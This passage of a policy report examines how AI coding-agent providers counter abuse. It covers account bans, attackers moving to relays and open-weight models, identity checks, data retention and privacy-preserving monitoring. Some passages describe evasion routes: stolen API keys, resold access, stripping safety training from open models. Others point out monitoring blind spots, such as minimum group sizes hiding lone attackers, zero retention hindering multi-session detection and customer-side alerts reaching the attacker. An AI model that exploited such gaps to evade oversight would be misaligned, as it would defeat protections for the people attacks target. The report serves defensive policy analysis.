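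The rule is least useful for stolen accounts. A token from a free batch costs a thief almost nothing, so the thief profits as soon as it works. The provider can instead lower the account's daily value to the thief. Spending caps limit how much a thief can take, and shorter-lived keys stop working sooner after they are stolen. Neither measure requires the provider to recognize the thief, though both can interrupt honest users' work.

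### Where displaced attackers go

Tougher checks can also move abuse somewhere else (displacement). In an early example, spammers abandoned .cn after the Chinese registry's crackdown, which Liu and colleagues studied in 2011. After the price increase, a Chinese domain had to earn about 67 times as much to pay for itself, while domains under other endings remained cheap. Spam recipients may have gained very little, since a scam works about as well under another country's ending.

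Banned users can switch services most easily when the substitute is equally good. An intruder may find another company's coding agent nearly as useful as the one they lost. A relay may offer the same model, though its users can be less sure what it actually supplies. Britain's cybersecurity agency described resold access as one of the routes when it reported the rise in attacks in fall 2026.

Cloud hosts have had similar trouble with resellers. MaxiDed, a criminal hosting business that Dutch police shut down in 2018, resold servers from ordinary hosting companies to customers who wanted to ignore those companies' rules. If one host disconnected a server, MaxiDed could offer the customer one from another host. AI providers face the same problem if they ban a relay's accounts one at a time, so they need to act against the whole relay, including the machines it uses and the people who supply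 its accounts.

An attacker can avoid providers' checks altogether by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bitsight, a cyber risk and threat intelligence vendor, followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Pogorelec reports that skilled actors were moving toward these models. Forum members ranked the models by how readily they complied with requests, and some members removed the safety training themselves.

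One reseller offered GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official API. Bitsight counted what people discussed, not what they used in attacks. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49 percent over the same period, probably in part because criminals had moved to closed channels, so changes in forum discussion are a poor measure of changes in crime.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones. That gap may matter a great deal to someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software, but it matters less for attacks that older models could already carry out. The Chinese espionage group used Claude in September 2025, and the best open models are probably more capable now than Claude was then. Keeping such a group off Claude today might therefore slow and inconvenience it without stopping it.

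The largest open models need expensive hardware, which many attackers will rent from a cloud host. The host can still check who is paying and respond to complaints about attacks from its servers, but it has much less evidence than a coding agent provider because it doesn't normally see the prompts.

### Why delay still helps

Closing an account delays an attacker and may give victims time to respond, even if a determined attacker will always find another account or model (the argument from displacement). One ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, or more than one organization an hour. If losing an account had stopped that attacker for six hours, about seven organizations would have had six more hours to change their passwords.

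The delay helps much more if the provider warns potential victims. An organization that doesn't know about the attack probably won't change anything in those six hours, and the attacker will arrive later.

Delays of months can also help. While open models catch up with the best commercial ones, defenders can use the commercial models to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. The Glasswing partners are already doing this, though finding a flaw only protects people once someone fixes it.

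Not everyone who loses an account will carry on at the same pace. Suppose a provider removes 100 intruders who would each have done the same amount of damage. If 30 give up and 70 move to a relay or an open model that lets them work only half as fast, the total damage falls by 65 percent. If all 100 switch to something equally good within an hour, it hardly falls. The provider's own records would show 100 closed accounts in both cases, so measuring the benefit would require following attackers across several services.

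## What the checks cost in privacy

Nearly everyone a provider checks is honest, so most of the privacy lost is that of honest customers. Somebody has to hold copies of their identity documents, and software or a person has to read their work. If the provider can link the documents to the work, it can identify the customer behind every session.

Someone who steals the passport scan of the tester hired by the hospital can impersonate her. A thief can also learn from her session logs how to break into the hospital's systems. Police or a court can use the combined records to identify her and see everything she asked the agent to do.

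### Identity documents

Under Anthropic's privacy policy of July 8, 2026, which the website ConductAtlas has archived, an identity check may collect an image of the customer's identity document, details such as its number and the holder's date of birth, a photo or video of the customer, and the result of the check. It may also collect "facial geometry templates", the lists of numbers that software uses to compare faces.

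Persona holds the document and selfie. Anthropic can look at them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy or store the images. Anthropic also decides how long Persona keeps them. According to one version of its help page, Persona must delete the data within set limits, but the page doesn't give those limits. OpenAI uses Persona to check businesses that apply to its cyber program. Its retention rules for API customers cover prompts and outputs, but not identity documents such as passports.

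Illinois law requires a company to destroy face templates once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Companies that collect templates without proper consent face penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Facebook settled one such case for $650 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

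Anthropic isn't consistent about how it may use customers' identity documents. On its help page, it promises to use verification data only to confirm who a customer is, but later adds legal and safety obligations. Under its privacy policy, it may also use the data to investigate abuse and security problems. The broader use makes sense, because a provider that couldn't compare a new passport with those of banned customers would lose much of the benefit of checking. But Anthropic should tell customers about it on the page that explains how to submit a passport.

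Identity documents that companies collect can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had got into a system used by an outside customer service company. The breach may have exposed images of government IDs from about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

Discord had told users that it deleted identity documents once it had confirmed their age group. That didn't protect people who appealed, because their images went through customer support instead. A provider therefore needs to delete the copies in its support and appeals systems as well as the originals. Anthropic views identity images on Persona's platform, which should help as long as customers don't also attach their passports to help requests.

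The Next Web reports that about 2,500 files of Persona data were accessible on a US government-authorized system, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Persona denied allegations that the files revealed wider surveillance. Discord, which had used Persona for age checks, dropped the company in 2026.

### What a coding session contains

Chatbot users mostly choose what to type, but a coding agent opens files itself and may read far more than the customer had in mind. If a developer asks it to find out why a hospital's booking page is slow, the agent might read the page's source code, a settings file containing the database password, and an error log full of the names of patients who never agreed to send anything to an AI company.

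Source code can also be a trade secret. Factory, which builds coding agents, calls its customers' code and data "some of their most valuable intellectual property" in Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Regulated companies told Anthropic that when they trust another company with their data, they have to notify all their customers and change contracts. Some must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

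The table shows how long the companies keep the material, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and OpenAI's API data rules. They may keep it longer to comply with the law or enforce their policies.

| Data | Who holds it | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and selfies from Anthropic's identity checks | Persona | Not stated |
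| Claude consumer conversations that the user deletes | Anthropic | 30 days after deletion |
| Consumer chats and coding sessions that the user allows for training | Anthropic | 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Consumer sessions flagged as policy violations | Anthropic | 2 years, or 7 years for the safety scores |
| Ordinary Claude API traffic | Anthropic | 30 days |
| Ordinary OpenAI API traffic | OpenAI | 30 days in abuse monitoring logs |

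When malicious customers are rare, most automated flags are probably wrong. The two-year limit may therefore apply to many innocent security testers, and their safety scores may be kept for seven years.

Anthropic says its staff can't, by default, read the conversations it retains from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in some cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. These controls protect customers from curious employees, but reviewers may still read an honest customer's conversations if ordinary security work triggers a flag.

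An employer may keep its staff's work for much longer. Anthropic's API documentation describes a Compliance API that lets organizations retrieve records of their members' activity, including transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines. The default storage period is six years.

### What zero data retention protects

Zero data retention is the strongest protection against a later leak or demand for prompts and outputs, because the provider has no copy to leak or hand over. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and didn't affect API customers with zero data retention.

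But the arrangement doesn't cover individual Claude plans, even when subscribers use Claude Code. It also generally excludes uploaded files, agents that run on Anthropic's machines, and code that Claude executes there. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it may know that a classifier flagged a session but have no text to check whether the flag was right.

Zero data retention makes attacks spread over several sessions harder to detect, which is why Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention requirement. Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that the requirement would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

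Both companies have since tried to monitor several sessions together without showing their staff the text. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can leave the records in the customer's own storage, and it sends any warnings to the customer. Anthropic's employees don't have to review the warnings, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

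OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, Private Safety Processing. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it seems. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the conversation.

OpenAI's version should work better if the customer is the attacker, because OpenAI at least learns that something serious may be happening. Under Anthropic's version, the attacker could receive the warning.

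OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models. It then usually keeps the content encrypted and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep flagged content and let people read it. In both cases it promises to notify the customer in writing first. Honest companies need that notice to protect their own clients, but it also gives a malicious customer time to leave before OpenAI starts keeping evidence.

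Individual developers have fewer options. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for organizations, and OpenAI's system doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A freelancer may therefore have to give the provider more access to clients' code than a large company would.

### What verified security testers give up

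Passing a provider's security review doesn't give a customer more privacy. OpenAI's approval, for example, doesn't include zero data retention. When OpenAI expanded its cyber defense program in April 2026, it warned that it might further restrict some capabilities where it couldn't see how customers used them, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

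Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers Mythos, the model it gives to approved testers. An organization may be able to keep the retained records in its own storage, but an independent researcher generally can't.

A tester can therefore end up giving the provider her passport, a description of her work and a month's record of weaknesses in her clients' systems. If her contract with the hospital forbids this, she needs the hospital's permission or a model she can run herself.

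A provider can reasonably monitor people more closely when it gives them a model with fewer safeguards. But it should tell applicants what data it will keep, and for how long, before they upload anything about a client.

### Who can get a named record

An identity check connects a person to an account and, through it, to the agent's work. Anthropic separates flagged conversations from the user's ID when it trains its safety classifiers on them, but it may reconnect the two. The January policy allowed this only to enforce the Usage Policy, while the July policy also allows it to enforce the Terms of Service, which cover much more than dangerous uses.

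The July policy also changed what Anthropic says about sharing personal data with police and other authorities. The January policy already let Anthropic disclose data to assist government investigations, or to third parties if it decided this was necessary to protect someone's safety or prevent fraud. Some summaries got this wrong, including AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Privacy Policy Update Removes a Key User Protection*, which claims that the January policy protected users' data unless a court or legal process required disclosure.

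The July text does name law enforcement explicitly. It allows disclosure if Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for one of several purposes:

- complying with the law or an enforceable government request;
- preventing serious harm to people or property;
- detecting, preventing or addressing fraud or other illegal activity;
- enforcing its terms, or protecting the rights, property or safety of Anthropic, its users or others.

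The new wording differs mainly in explicitly mentioning serious harm to property and illegal activity in general. The January policy was vague enough to permit much of this already, so the change clarifies Anthropic's discretion but doesn't obviously broaden it much. The new wording applies to individual plans, and separate agreements govern business customers' content. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded another change to the policy on September 12, so the clause may have changed again.

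Anthropic separately promises to disclose customer information to governments only in response to valid legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, or in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. It generally notifies the user and, for business accounts, asks the government to approach the business first.

The two statements can be consistent, because one covers government requests and the other also covers information that Anthropic volunteers. Anthropic would require legal process if police asked who was using an account, but its privacy policy would let it report an extortionist it discovered itself to police without waiting for a request. Customers would understand this more easily if Anthropic explained the difference in one place.

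Government requests for user data have been rare so far. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It received 20 requests for other information, such as names and email addresses, and provided data for seven. It received no emergency requests. Authorities also made seven requests to preserve data for 29 accounts while they sought legal process.

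These figures predate Anthropic's identity checks, and police may make more requests once they know that the company can link conversations to passports. The figures also exclude anything Anthropic disclosed voluntarily. US national security requests are reported separately, a year late and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

### South Korea's real-name law

From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify people's identities before letting them post comments, usually by checking names against resident registration numbers. People could still post under a nickname, but the website's operator knew who they were. In 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

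In the best-known official figures, malicious comments fell slightly, from 13.9 percent of all comments in 2007 to 13.0 percent in 2008. Daegon Cho and colleagues found in 2012 that the law had significantly reduced abusive language overall, so it probably had some effect. But many people who insulted others were apparently willing to do it from an account linked to their real name.

The harm to privacy was much larger. In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both run by SK Communications, when South Korea had about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. Anyone who got a usable name and registration number could pass the same kind of identity check as the person they belonged to, so leaks like this also made the checks less reliable.

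In August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased and noted that users had moved to foreign websites. It concluded that the benefits didn't justify the burden on free speech and the risk of leaks.

The law applied to speech, and intruders may have more reason than rude commenters to fear police, so an identity check could deter some people from hacking even though the law barely deterred insults. But a provider that checked everyone would create the same target for thieves, and the most determined attackers would still use somebody else's identity.

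### Whether people avoid lawful topics

Keeping records can harm people even if nobody ever misuses them, because people may avoid lawful topics when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government also fell after the revelations.

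Reading about terrorism and searching for such terms are generally legal, so some of the people who stopped were probably doing nothing wrong. The studies can't rule out every other explanation, such as changing interest in the news. Government surveillance is more frightening than a software company's abuse team, so a company's checks may have a smaller effect.

Students and independent researchers are probably the most likely to hold back from asking coding agents security questions. A student who wants to understand how ransomware spreads might not ask if the question could lead to a request for her passport. That would also harm cyber defense, because some of these students would otherwise become security professionals.

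Nobody seems to have measured whether identity checks deter customers of coding agents from asking lawful security questions. A provider could measure this fairly easily by introducing a check for a random half of eligible customers and comparing how often each half asks such questions. The provider would need only the totals for each half, not a record of who asked what.

### Checking fewer people

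The simplest way to reduce the cost is to ask fewer people for documents, by using step-up checks instead of universal ones.

For the earlier imaginary service with 2 million accounts, 200 of them malicious, checking every customer would mean collecting 2 million sets of documents. If the provider checked only customers flagged by a monitor that catches 90 percent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it would collect about 20,200 sets and still check 180 of the 200 malicious accounts. A thief who stole the whole collection would get about a hundredth as many passports.

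The people the provider does ask for identification lose privacy, because the check connects their names to work that a monitor has already flagged as suspicious. Many of them will be security testers. The provider can reduce this harm by first asking for something less sensitive, such as confirmation from a client.

A step-up check would probably have inconvenienced the data extortionist, whose agent scanned thousands of systems. He would have had to leave the service, show identification or hire someone else to show theirs. When an API key is stolen, the provider can ask the account's owner to confirm the activity, so it doesn't need a passport. Anthropic and OpenAI already use selective identity checks.

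### Deleting documents after the check

The provider can also keep the result of an identity check but delete the document images. A provider that checks 1,000 people a day and keeps the images for three years would hold about 1.1 million sets at a time. Deleting them after 30 days, which leaves time for an appeal, would reduce that to 30,000.

Deletion makes it harder to recognize a banned customer who returns. The provider can keep a scrambled version of the document number, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of new documents. It should add a secret key to the calculation and store the key separately. Without a key, a thief who steals the hashes could recover the document numbers. If passport numbers have nine digits, there are only a billion possibilities, and a fast computer can hash them all and look for matches within seconds.

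The hash still reveals that the same document has appeared before, and it stops working when the customer gets a new passport. Deletion also weakens one of the main deterrents, because the provider would have no copy of the document to give police. The provider could reasonably keep the documents of customers it bans for confirmed crimes and delete everyone else's. This policy would not have made any of the attackers in Anthropic's published cases harder to catch, since no provider says a stored passport led to any of them being caught.

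Discord's experience shows that companies already delete documents but can miss copies. Anthropic and Persona may also delete documents promptly, but customers can't tell without a published limit on how long they are kept.

### Summaries that hide individuals

A provider can also look for misuse without having people read individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio works in several steps:

1. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
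2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model gives each group a title and a short description.
4. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
5. Analysts see the remaining groups, not the conversations behind them.

An analyst might learn, without seeing any names, that hundreds of people are building fake bank login pages. But the software still has to read everything, and a summary can reveal a secret if only one company is working on a certain product.

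The minimum group size protects that company, but it also hides a lone attacker. Anthropic did use Clio to find the Russian-speaking malware developer. But to ban someone, investigators need to trace a suspicious group back to the account, so the safety version of such a tool can't be fully anonymous. Summaries are therefore better for finding new kinds of misuse than for proving a particular customer guilty.

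OpenAI's Private Safety Processing can flag an account for action, but an investigator can't check the evidence without the customer's help. That should make OpenAI more cautious about permanent bans, since an honest customer may have to reveal confidential work to defend itself.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

A digital credential can prove one fact about a customer while hiding the rest. Someone buying alcohol, for example, only needs to show that they are old enough, but a physical driver's license also reveals their name and address. Digital driver's licenses can often reveal only that the holder is over 18, but Anthropic doesn't accept them.

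In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a credential to show that its holder is a real person who has only one credential from that issuer. The issuer could be a government or another trusted organization.

One way to build it starts with a secret number on the person's phone. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person without an existing credential, then digitally signs the secret without seeing it. When the person opens an account, the phone calculates a pseudonym:

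pseudonym = *F*(secret, name of the service)

*F* is a one-way function, so nobody can practically recover the secret from the pseudonym. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the issuer signed the secret but doesn't reveal it. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at Anthropic, so a ban would apply to any new account opened with that credential. Their pseudonym at OpenAI would be different, and the two companies couldn't link the person's accounts by comparing pseudonyms.

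This would help most against people who open many accounts. The Iranian malware developer with 16 one-person organizations would have needed 15 other people's credentials, or credentials from several issuers. It would not have stopped the ShinyHunters affiliates, who used real customers' keys. A state-backed group might also get as many credentials as it wanted if its government issued them.

Recruits already pass identity checks for strangers, and they can sell credentials too. The earlier black market for iris scans involved World, the best-known proof-of-personhood project. Its volunteers and paid recruits may be genuine people, but a service can't tell who uses their credentials afterward. Requiring holders to renew their credentials in person would make it harder for others to use them, but it would also inconvenience everyone more.

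The credential would also protect paying customers less than free users, because a payment card usually reveals the customer's name anyway. A user's pseudonym differs from one service to the next, so services couldn't use it to share a list of banned users. Adler and colleagues chose that limitation deliberately, because a credential that connected everything a person did online would be a powerful tool for surveillance.

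Other anonymous credentials are already in everyday use. Apple devices can use Privacy Pass to show websites that a request probably comes from a real device, so the owner doesn't have to solve a CAPTCHA. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026 that should let people share selected facts instead of a whole document. No major coding agent provider appears to accept personhood credentials in place of an identity check.

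For security work, proof that a user has permission to test a system would be more useful than proof that the user is a real person. For example, a hospital could digitally sign a statement that the holder of a certain credential may test its booking system until June 30. The tester could show this statement to the provider without giving her name. The provider would learn which hospital she was testing, but it would see that from the agent's work anyway.

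Neither the data extortionist nor the Chinese espionage group could easily have produced such a statement from their victims. An intruder who had stolen a victim's signing key could forge one, so the hospital would need to keep its own key off the systems under test. The provider would also need a reliable way to tell which key belongs to which hospital. No coding agent provider appears to offer this yet, although the digital signatures it needs have existed for decades.
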